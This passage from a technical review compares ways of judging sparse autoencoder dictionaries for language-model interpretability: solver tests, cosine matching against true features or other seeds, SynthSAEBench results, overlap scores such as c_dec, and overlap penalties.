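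The difference in dictionary quality may come partly from the amount of training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 examples in the frozen-dictionary test, so with 5,000 atoms and ten active at a time, each atom appeared in about ten examples. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, each atom appeared in at least 4,800 examples when all atoms were equally likely. But more data does not fully solve the problem. Choi and colleagues' TopK SAE with 12,288 atoms still learned almost nothing about the true directions. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues raised the number of examples from 100 to 100,000 in experiments with 100 atoms, the codes of ReLU and TopK SAEs barely improved.

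### Counting active atoms and setting the penalty

Sparsity is harder to match with FISTA than with matching pursuit, because λ controls the number of active atoms only indirectly. In the table, Choi and colleagues matched it exactly for TopK, with 60 active atoms for both encoder and solver, but not for ReLU. With a dictionary of 9,216 atoms, the ReLU encoder used 62.5 atoms on average and the solver used 92.8, so some of the improvement in that row may come from using more atoms.

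The mismatch can also favour the encoder. When some atoms were moderately more common than others, a ReLU SAE with 6,144 atoms used 116 per example, while the solver used 66. The solver explained about the same variance (0.668, against 0.659 for the encoder) and raised the code correlation from 0.713 to 0.830. Extra active atoms therefore cannot explain the improvement in this case.

Counting active atoms can require choosing a cutoff. O'Neill and colleagues trained a dictionary on GPT-2 Small activations with a solver that left no coefficient at exactly zero. After they discarded coefficients below 0.00001, about 19 remained per activation. A different cutoff would have changed the measured sparsity, and possibly which method looked better at a given sparsity.

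Shrinkage complicates the comparison because encoders trained with a penalty on the sum of coefficients learn to underestimate them. A solver without that penalty may reconstruct better just by correcting their size. To check for this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and learned a scale and shift for each atom. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE. Shrinkage alone also did not explain why the solver helped the ordinary SAE more than the gated one.

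When the solver uses the penalty instead, its error can make the dictionary look worse than it is. This may be why variance explained falls from 0.268 to 0.249 in the fourth row of the table, although the solver also used fewer atoms there, 71 against 87. Code correlation is less sensitive to this error, because multiplying all of an atom's coefficients by the same factor doesn't change it. Refitting the coefficients without the penalty can correct the error, but this depends on the solver having chosen the right atoms. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues refitted coefficients on the wrong supports that their SAEs had selected, the code correlation got worse.

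### Better reconstruction from wrong atoms

On a real network, researchers usually have only the reconstruction to judge the codes by, and it can improve when the codes don't. The 9,216-atom TopK dictionary in the table has a matched cosine of 0.227. With the same number of active atoms, the solver raises the variance explained from 0.403 to 0.427, but the code correlation stays at 0.048. The solver approximates the activations slightly better, but still with the wrong directions. A wrong dictionary can even reconstruct better than the true one at the same sparsity.

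A low error from the solver is thus weak evidence for a dictionary. A high error is stronger evidence against it, because if a good solver with a reasonable number of active atoms leaves most of the activation unexplained, either the dictionary lacks important directions or the activations are not sparse sums of directions.

### The encoder's influence on the dictionary

Discarding the encoder after training does not undo its effect on the atoms. Choi and colleagues tested this effect by using a solver during training as well. The resulting dictionaries and codes were almost perfect in all sixteen of their synthetic settings, including those where ReLU and TopK SAEs failed. The failures in the table were therefore avoidable for data of that kind. The frozen-dictionary test correctly shows that the atoms are faulty, but the encoder may have caused the fault during training.

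The solver may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also refits the coefficients before each update and penalises close similarity between atoms that are active together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained dictionaries with FISTA without these additions and on far fewer examples. The code correlation was high for small dictionaries but fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 atoms.

The sparsity used in training also affects how well a dictionary works with a solver. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs trained with about 100 active atoms had better dictionaries than those trained with about ten, even when the solver could use only ten. Someone choosing an SAE for ten-atom codes by comparing encoders at that sparsity would have overlooked the better dictionary. They suggest this could be partly an artefact, because ordinary SAEs tend to have many barely active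 atoms that inflate the count of active atoms.

The amortisation gap also depends on the test data. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an SAE on activations that contained either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. Adding a layer to the encoder made its codes almost perfect on those pairs. But when features 1 and 3 occurred together, the deeper encoder still encoded every activation as one of the training pairs. A solver with the true dictionary processes the new pair in the same way as the others. A test on combinations seen in training can therefore show almost no gap for an encoder that fails on new ones.

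### Whether the network can use the solver's code

Some researchers doubt that a code from an iterative solver is the right one to look for. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave the question open, but they describe an argument from earlier work on SAEs that a network is unlikely to use a feature if only an iterative algorithm can extract it from the network's activations. On this view, it is an advantage that a simple encoder can find only features that a linear reading predicts well.

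O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction too strict, because activations result from many rounds of non-linear computation. On GPT-2 Small, an SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder had a median automated-labelling score of 0.83 out of 1, against about 0.6 for a standard SAE. Their solver-based method also scored about 0.6, though they suspect that poor tuning lowered its score. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect.

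The objection has less force when the solver is used only to score a dictionary. Even if a later layer reads a feature with a single dot product and tolerates some interference from other features, the feature's direction is still a property of the network, and a solver can help to show whether the dictionary contains it. But the solver may also reach a low error by combining atoms in ways that correspond to nothing the network computes. Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the dictionary contains the network's features.

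## Comparison with known features or another training run

A solver can test how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but a dictionary with the wrong atoms can still reconstruct them well. Checking the atoms themselves requires comparing them with a second dictionary, either the true one in synthetic data or one from another training run on the same data with a different random seed.

### Pairing the atoms

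For dictionaries A and B with n unit-length atoms each, the matched cosine is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|,$$

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the atoms. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. If one dictionary is larger, the average covers only as many pairs as the smaller one has atoms.

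Nearest-neighbour cosine does not require one-to-one matching. For each atom in one dictionary, it takes the highest cosine with any atom in the other, then averages these values. Some papers instead report the share of atoms whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of at least 0.7.

The two measures disagree when several atoms copy one feature. Suppose the true features are three perpendicular directions, and an SAE learns

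$$(1, 0, 0), \qquad (0.98, 0.2, 0), \qquad (0.98, 0, 0.2).$$

Every learned atom is close to the first true feature, so the nearest-neighbour cosine, averaged over the learned atoms, is 0.99. The best one-to-one pairing has cosines of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, which average to a matched cosine of 0.47. The nearest-neighbour cosine also falls to 0.47 if it is averaged over the true features instead, so it depends on which dictionary is used for the average.

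With two training runs, nearest-neighbour comparison can miss duplicates in both directions. If one run learns features 1, 1 and 2, and the other learns 1, 2 and 2, every atom has a nearest neighbour with cosine 1 in the other run, although the matched cosine is only 0.67. But if both runs learn 1, 1 and 2, the matched cosine is 1 despite the duplicates. One-to-one pairing penalises duplicates only when the runs have different numbers of copies of the same feature.

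Unrelated dictionaries do not score zero on either measure, because an atom with thousands of possible partners will be fairly close to one of them by chance. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calculates the expected score from the distribution of cosines between random directions. If F(x) is the probability that one pair has an absolute cosine of at most x, the probability that all n candidates do is F(x)ⁿ. For 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the average nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.15. The paper's shortcut formula, √(ln n/d), gives 0.11, which is too low. In 64 dimensions, even 256 random atoms give about 0.35. The worst dictionary in the frozen-dictionary table above had a matched cosine with the truth of 0.181, barely above what random atoms would score.

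### When the data determine the atoms

Comparing runs makes most sense if the data allow only one answer. The classical theorems, such as the one by Hillar and Sommer that Song and colleagues use, guarantee this under conditions of roughly the following kind:

- Each activation is a sum of so few atoms that its code is unique.
- The supports vary enough to separate every atom from its companions.
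- The data contain enough examples of each combination, with varied coefficients.
- The learned dictionary has the same number of atoms as there are features.

Language model activations may break all four. Nobody knows how many features are active at once, and a concept with a curved representation is not a sum of a few fixed directions.

Varied supports matter because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose two perpendicular features are always both on, each with a strength between 1 and 2. Every activation can then be written as a non-negative combination of either the two true atoms or the wrong pair, (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The wrong pair's coefficients have a sum about 25% smaller, so a penalty on that sum favours the wrong pair.

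Hierarchy causes a related problem. The identifiability theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires, for each atom, two observed supports that share only that atom. If "dog" is on whenever "poodle" is, any two supports that contain "poodle" also share "dog", so the condition fails for "poodle" no matter how much data there is.

A rare feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears only fifty times in 500 million, which is too few to show it in many different combinations with other features. Language models also probably have far more features than any SAE has atoms.

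Even when the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it. Choi and colleagues point out that guarantees for methods that alternate between updating codes and atoms can require a starting point close to the true dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows how badly training can go from a random start. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and the average number active at once was at most about eight. Every feature was independent in some settings, and in others half or all of the features belonged to parent-child pairs.

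None of the 200 ReLU SAEs in the main experiment recovered the dictionary, although they reconstructed the data almost perfectly. The typical true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73 with its nearest atom, not far above the 0.35 expected by chance, and the codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of active atoms. Doubling the training time in the best setting with 256 atoms raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with ordinary small batches, also failed. Parent-child pairs made little difference, so they were not the main cause of the failure.

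### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench is the largest standard test of this kind. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with random directions adjusted slightly to reduce their overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that this overlap is about the same as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The features are correlated. Most of them (10,880) form 128 trees, each with a root and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be on only when its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be on at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. A child's strength also rises with its parent's. Features in different trees, and the 5,504 features outside the trees, are correlated more weakly. The most common features are on in up to 40% of examples and the rarest in about one in 2,000. On average,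 34 features are on at a time.

The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 atoms, a quarter as many as there are features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 of these SAEs, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity. Their matched cosine similarities with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, well above chance but far from complete recovery. The best type in the original paper was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input on their own.

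The ranking depends on how researchers train the SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same benchmark with its own training settings and reports nearest-neighbour cosines. With 100 active atoms, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.375, the lowest of four types, while TopK SAEs scored 0.825. The different measure and the high number of active atoms may contribute to the reversal, but a recovery score clearly depends on more than the SAE type.

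Because the benchmark also supplies the true codes, it can score the encoder separately using F1, which is 1 if each atom is active exactly when its matching feature is on. Making feature strengths more variable raised the matched cosine of every SAE type but lowered its F1, so the encoder detected features less accurately even though the atoms matched them better.

Conversely, an SAE can detect features accurately even when its dictionary directions are less accurate. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, search for better SAE designs on the benchmark, largely without supervision. The resulting SAE raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching classifiers trained directly on the true labels, but the matched cosine rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. On this benchmark, its atoms are active at almost exactly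 the right times, even though a typical one still points about 33 degrees away from its feature. Chanin suspects that the design is partly over-tuned to the benchmark.

The shortage of atoms can explain such an error. Suppose the dictionary has room for feature f but not for a perpendicular feature g, which is on only when f is on, and then only half the time. Even if the encoder detects f perfectly, the atom with the lowest squared error points along f + g/2, the average contribution of the two features when f is on. This atom has a cosine of 0.89 with f. Chanin measured this effect by fitting 4,096 atoms to the true codes, which gave a matched cosine of only about 0.87. Better encoding alone is therefore unlikely to improve a dictionary of this size much, as long as training rewards only reconstruction.

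More powerful encoding can make the atoms worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, SAEs with matching-pursuit encoders explained more of the variance, but their matched cosine fell. The other SAE types explained less variance, as expected when features overlap more.

### Agreement between seeds

For real networks, estimates of how well two runs agree vary widely. Song and colleagues report a matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) write that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found only 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan's own figure is 44% to 68% of atoms, across ten language models.

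Part of the difference comes from comparing an average cosine with the share of atoms above a cutoff. But in the Pythia-160M experiment, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings for each SAE type and kept the ones with the highest matched cosine across three runs, so their result reflects careful tuning rather than a typical pair of runs.

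Common features agreed more closely than rare ones. Features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the 33 most common averaged 0.96. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of the features' automatically written descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

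An average over the dictionary can hide disagreement between runs about the atoms that most affect the network's predictions. Delisle and Tan ranked atoms by how much worse the network predicted text when they removed each atom from the reconstruction. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 atoms had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 atoms picked at random.

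They trace this to a few enormous values in the activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction, v. One atom along v can represent this part of the activation, but so can a pair:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{v+u}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{v-u}{\sqrt2}$$

for any unit vector u perpendicular to v. With 64 atoms available, TopK has no reason to prefer the single atom, so each run can choose a different u. Two atoms that share v but have unrelated u's have a cosine of about 0.5, below the 0.7 cutoff. Only about 1% of the live atoms were of this mixed kind, so they barely affect the average for the whole dictionary.

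A penalty on the sum of coefficients does distinguish the two solutions, because the penalty is 1 for the single atom and √2 for the pair. Adding it to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 atoms that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with such a penalty more consistent than TopK at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK among the most consistent types, so which type is more consistent seems to depend on the network and on tuning.

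### Reconstruction converges before the atoms agree

Runs can also disagree because they were trained too briefly, even if reconstruction error has stopped improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer that did arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At that point, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their nearest-neighbour cosine then rose for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73.

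That figure has to be judged against the random baseline, which is about 0.30 at this size, so 0.73 is 2.44 times chance. On a layer of Pythia-410M, where activations have 1,024 dimensions, dictionaries of various sizes reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance with enough training. If they had between 1,000 and 10,000 atoms, the baseline would be around 0.11 to 0.13 and the cosines only about 0.5 to 0.6. The small transformer's dictionaries would then rank higher by raw cosine but lower by ratio. The ratio is not sufficient alone either, because its maximum is lower when the baseline is higher.

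*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same pattern in experiments with limited computing power. Similarity between runs could be within 1.5% of the random baseline when reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training made the atoms more alike across runs, but agreement between the codes and between the atoms' effects on the network lagged behind.

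Plascencia's training curves suggest how this can happen. Reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, and then the sparsity penalty fell very slowly as the atoms rotated. Many dictionaries reconstruct almost equally well, so once the error is low, training selects among them only through the weaker pressure for sparsity. Longer training does not always fix this, since Plascencia's SAEs stopped improving while still far from the true features.

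### Whether agreement indicates truth

Suppose an atom from each of two runs has a cosine of c with the same true feature f, and let u and u′ be the unit directions of their errors. The cosine between the two atoms is then

$$c^2 + (1 - c^2)\langle u, u'\rangle.$$

If the errors are unrelated, the second term is close to zero in high dimensions, so two runs agree less well with each other than with the truth. A cosine of 0.80 between runs would then correspond to about 0.89 with the truth. If the errors are identical, the runs agree perfectly whatever c is.

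In one synthetic test by Song and colleagues, with 80 atoms for 800 features, the matched cosine was 0.75 with the truth and 0.60 between runs, close to the 0.56 predicted if the runs' errors are unrelated. In another, with 160 atoms for 80 features, it was 0.95 with the truth but only 0.77 between runs, well below the predicted 0.90. Song and colleagues explain that several spare atoms can serve equally well for one feature, so different runs end up with different ones. The scoring probably adds to the gap, because the comparison with the truth includes only the best 80 pairs, whereas the comparison between runs includes all 160 atoms. Low agreement between runs can therefore understate how many true features a dictionary contains.

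Choi and colleagues compared agreement between training runs with recovery of the true features, across 16 synthetic settings and several training methods. The correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This is good evidence that agreement can distinguish success from failure on such data, but weaker evidence that it can rank two similar SAEs. The settings ranged from almost perfect recovery to almost none, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The features were also random directions without a hierarchy, and each dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were features. These choices remove some of the main reasons for every run to make the same mistake.

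Duplicate atoms can distort the comparison on real activations. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 12,288 atoms on the vision model CLIP, with and without coefficient refitting and the similarity penalty, the two additions to their solver-based method.

| Training method | Matched cosine between runs | Duplicate atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 0.84 | 9,270 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 5,564 |
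| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 |
| With both | 0.78 | 1 |

Matched cosine is higher for the version with refitting alone, even though 45% of its atoms are duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, that version's score fell, while the full method's score stayed high. A feature with ten copies in both runs counts ten times in the average, and the features that get duplicated may well be the easiest to find again. The experiment shows that a dictionary with fewer distinct atoms can score higher, but not which dictionary is closer to CLIP's true features, since those are unknown. Reporting the score both before and after removing duplicates would expose the problem.

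### Errors that every seed repeats

Removing duplicates doesn't help if all the runs share the same bias, as with the 0.87 ceiling on SynthSAEBench. With the codes fixed at their true values, finding the atoms is an ordinary least-squares problem, which has a single solution unless the codes are redundant. Every seed should therefore arrive at the same dictionary, so the runs would have a matched cosine of 1 with each other but only 0.87 with the true atoms.

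Training procedures can also create temporary agreement between runs. Liu found that resampling, which replaces atoms that have stopped activating, raised the nearest-neighbour cosine between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the cosine later fell below the level of runs without resampling. Resampling methods often point the new atoms toward badly reconstructed inputs, and two runs on the same data may have had many of those inputs in common.

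The training objective itself can favour wrong atoms. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies classical dictionary learning, with a penalty on the sum of coefficients and no encoder, and derives a condition that every optimum must satisfy. For two atoms i and j with non-negative coefficients, it requires

$$-\langle d_i, d_j\rangle \;\in\; \left[\min\left(\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j} - 1\right),\; \max\left(\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j} - 1\right)\right],$$

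where z̄_j is the average coefficient of atom j over all inputs, and the minimum and maximum cover only inputs on which atom i is off. Let i be "dog" and j be "poodle". When "dog" is off, "poodle" is always off too, so both ends of the range are −1. The condition then holds only if the cosine between the atoms is 1. Separate atoms for "dog" and "poodle" therefore cannot be optimal, even if the network represents the two concepts along separate directions.

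This is the merging of parent and child described earlier. If the directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the sparsity penalty for a poodle is 2 with the faithful code and √2 with the merged atom, so every run that optimises the objective well tends to learn the same wrong atom.

It is less certain whether trained SAEs get close enough to the optimum for this to matter. Dorrell's results suggest that they do, since real SAEs satisfy the optimality conditions on their training data and violate them more as the data differ more from it. Plascencia found no merged atoms in 3,500 SAEs, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. But those SAEs had hardly learned the individual features, so they are weak evidence about what happens when training succeeds.

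Delisle and Tan's penalty experiment may show a milder version of the same problem. The penalty made the top-50 atoms recur almost perfectly, but 73% still combined a modest component along the dominant direction with something else. Some of these may be real features that overlap that direction, and others may be mixtures that the penalty made repeatable but not correct. More seeds with the same objective could not distinguish these cases, but comparing runs with different objectives might, because TopK and a coefficient penalty favour different wrong atoms.

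## Whether low coherence means better features

Overlap between atoms might reveal some of the mistakes that every training run repeats, and measuring it takes only one dictionary. The argument for treating low overlap as a sign of quality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network's true features overlap very little.
2. Faulty training produces atoms that mix several features.
3. Mixing makes atoms overlap more.
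4. Of two dictionaries for the same activations, the one with less overlap is therefore closer to the true features.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) gives an argument, credited to a researcher named Till, for requiring a dictionary's atoms to be nearly perpendicular. An activation can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, and a method that doesn't ensure nearly perpendicular atoms may settle on the wrong decomposition.

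### Mixing when too few atoms are active

The best evidence that training mixes features comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), which studies SAEs that activate fewer atoms than the input has features. In its simplest example, f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular features of strength 1. Only f₁ is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE can activate only one atom per input.

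With the correct atoms, the squared error is 0 when f₁ is on alone and 1 when both features are on, so the average is 0.4. Pointing the first atom along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ changes those errors to 0.31 and 0.08 and lowers the average to 0.15, but the cosine between the two atoms rises from 0 to 0.55. Keeping f₁ and replacing f₂ with (f₁ + f₂)/√2 would remove the error and raise the cosine to 0.71.

A more general proof works by tilting one correct atom by a small amount ε towards another feature. If the atom is active and the other feature is on but has no active atom, the squared error falls by about 2ε times the product of their strengths. In all other cases the error rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the overall error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum if some inputs contain more features than the SAE can activate.

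This proof assumes that the SAE has no offset, and in it the helpful tilt is always towards the missing feature. Trained SAEs behaved somewhat differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data with five features, an average of two on at a time, and correlated one feature with the other four. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch, and set that average to 1.8. Although training started from the correct dictionary, the other four atoms picked up a component of the correlated feature. The component had the same sign as the correlation and was absent when the correlation was zero. The offset probably explains the difference. It already supplies a missing feature's average contribution, so tilting an atom helps only if the feature is on more or less often than usual when that atom is active.

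The main test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time. SAEs with 11 active atoms learned the features exactly. With 18, some atoms were mixtures of features, but many were correct. With 5, every atom was a mixture, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when also limited to 5 active atoms. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

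The damage can also remain after its cause is removed. An SAE that started with 2 active atoms and gradually increased to 11 still had many wrong atoms at the end, whereas one that started with 20 and decreased to 11 learned the right ones.

### The c_dec score

To detect this mixing without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms:

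$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\langle d_i, d_j\rangle|.$$

The measure c_dec differs from the mean squared coherence defined earlier only in using absolute values instead of squares. In the 50-feature test, c_dec was lowest at 11 active atoms, which matches the true number of features active at once. With the same features packed into 40 dimensions, so that they had to overlap, the minimum was still at roughly 11. For SAEs with only 25 atoms, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once.

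Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so the test is weaker there. On Llama-3.2-1B, c_dec has a clear minimum as the number of active atoms varies. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it falls steeply up to about 200 active atoms and then stays nearly flat. Both curves level off near 200, where probing accuracy also peaks. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed use fewer than 100. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too sparse, because a flat curve doesn't show which setting is best.

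### Mixtures that c_dec misses

If every atom i contains a component γᵢ of the same extra feature and the true features are perpendicular, the cosine between atoms i and j is γᵢγⱼ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that mixing raises c_dec. But the increase is quadratic in the size of the components, so small mixtures are hard to detect against the overlap that superposition already causes. For random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec is about 0.0166. Adding a component of 0.1 along one common direction to every atom raises it to only about 0.0185.

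Other mixtures don't raise the overlap. The atoms (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 are perpendicular, although neither is a true feature. Similarly, an atom for "red square" and an atom for "blue circle" are perpendicular if the four underlying features are. Overlap appears when the dictionary also contains "red", or a second mixture such as "red circle".

Rotating a whole dictionary leaves every cosine between its atoms unchanged, so no score based on those cosines can measure whether the atoms point in the right directions. Even a random dictionary has very low overlap. A low c_dec is therefore informative only for dictionaries that have learned to reconstruct the activations, and even then only about mixtures that share a component.

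### Penalising overlap in training

If overlap is a symptom of mixing, training to reduce it might produce better features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OrtSAE* on two common faults, absorption and composition. In absorption, described earlier, a parent feature merges into its child's atom, so a "starts with E" atom stays off for "elephant". In composition, a single "red square" atom replaces separate atoms for "red" and "square".

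At each training step, they divide the atoms at random into groups and add a penalty for each group C:

$$\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \Bigl(\max_{j \in C,\, j \ne i} \langle d_i, d_j\rangle\Bigr)^2.$$

The penalty on each atom is based on its cosine similarity to its closest neighbour in the group. The cosine keeps its sign, so opposite atoms don't count as close. Grouping avoids comparing every pair of atoms, and a dictionary of 65,536 atoms has more than two billion pairs.

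On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 70 active atoms, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%, and the SAE learned 9% more distinct features. The average cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, close to that of a random dictionary. Reconstruction was slightly worse, which fits the finding that mixtures can reconstruct better than correct atoms.

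The score for removing spurious correlations improved by 6%. In this test, researchers switch off a few features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Other benchmark scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

The composition result is weak evidence of better features because it comes from the geometry of the atoms, which the penalty changes directly. It uses a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first and find that many atoms break down into simpler parts. Absorption and spurious correlations are better tests because they involve what the features do. But the encoder trains alongside the penalised dictionary, so the gains on these tests could come from better atoms, better codes or both.

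### Crowded atoms recur more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that training runs recover crowded atoms more consistently than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, reasoning that every run would be forced to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region would leave room for different arrangements. The result is evidence against treating overlap as a sign of faulty atoms, because if it were, isolated atoms should be the ones that training finds again.

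The experiment used TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms, trained with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 dimensions. An atom counted as stable if both of the other runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, and as unstable if neither did. Its crowding score was its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary.

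Crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816. This is the probability that a randomly chosen stable atom is more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 would be chance. Activation frequency, the usual predictor, reached only 0.610. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2 Small, with an AUROC of 0.698.

Crowding and stability are both computed from cosines, so they might be correlated because of the geometry alone. To test this, Lim and colleagues applied a random rotation to the other run's dictionary, which preserves all the cosines within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the first one. No match then reached 0.7, so they labelled the same proportion of atoms as before as stable, choosing those with the closest matches. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, so the original result depends on a real correspondence between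 the runs.

A crowded atom might still pass by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. To check, they compared when the matched atoms were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match but at most 0.03 for the second-best. The median correlation between an atom and its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary was also at most 0.03, so atoms can be close in direction without tending to be active together.

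These results don't directly contradict the findings on c_dec, because c_dec averages over all pairs of atoms. In a dictionary of 8,192 atoms, ten neighbours are about 0.1% of an atom's possible partners. Even if every atom had ten neighbours at a cosine of 0.5, c_dec would rise by less than 2% above its value for random directions. The results are a bigger problem for penalties on the nearest neighbour, which act most strongly on the kind of atom that recurs most often.

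Overlap also failed to predict stability when Lim and colleagues compared whole dictionaries. As they raised the number of active atoms from 64 to 256, atoms within a dictionary became less similar, but the share of stable atoms fell from 64% to 3%. At 256, most atoms never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

However, stable atoms aren't necessarily correct. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run represents with several atoms. But if every run merged the same common feature into many specific atoms, those atoms would also be crowded and stable. Unstable atoms aren't necessarily wrong, either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that atoms without a counterpart in another run are often quite interpretable. Lim and colleagues also used the same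 data order in every run, which probably made the atoms easier to match.

### Related features may lie close together

Some overlap between atoms may also be present in the network itself. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), pairs of atoms with higher cosine similarity tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. *From Flat to Hierarchical* designs its SAE for features that overlap little across levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level, as features for different dog breeds might.

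Choi and colleagues found possible examples in the vision model CLIP. A ReLU SAE had one atom for "beer bottle", while their solver-based method had five nearby atoms for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Each of the five had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the ReLU atom and about 0.5 with the other four. A "golden retriever" atom in a small dictionary corresponded to six atoms in a larger one, including ones for fur, tails and puppies.

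These cosines have two possible explanations, as with "dog" and "poodle" earlier. The network may represent the details along separate directions 60 degrees apart, or each atom may merge a shared beer direction with a perpendicular detail. Separating the atoms would help only in the second case, and we can't tell from the cosines alone which case holds.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that atoms are nearly perpendicular under a different inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product with

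$$d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_j.$$

This gives little support to the first premise. If all atoms have the same length under this inner product, their mean squared cosine equals the Welch minimum for any dictionary, because Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D is a projection of rank d, which fixes the sum of its squared entries. Near-duplicates would still stand out, but a low average would not be evidence about the network's features.

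### Selective penalties

A pair of close atoms affects reconstruction only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two atoms as the product of three quantities:

$$I_{ij} = \langle d_i, d_j\rangle \; \pi_{ij} \; M_{ij}.$$

Here πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both atoms are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their coefficients on those inputs. Suppose Mᵢⱼ is 4 for each of two pairs. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 that is active together once in 100,000 inputs has an interference of 0.000024. A pair with a cosine of 0.05 that is active together on 2% of inputs has an interference of 0.004, over 160 times as much, but a penalty on cosines alone would fall more heavily on the first pair.

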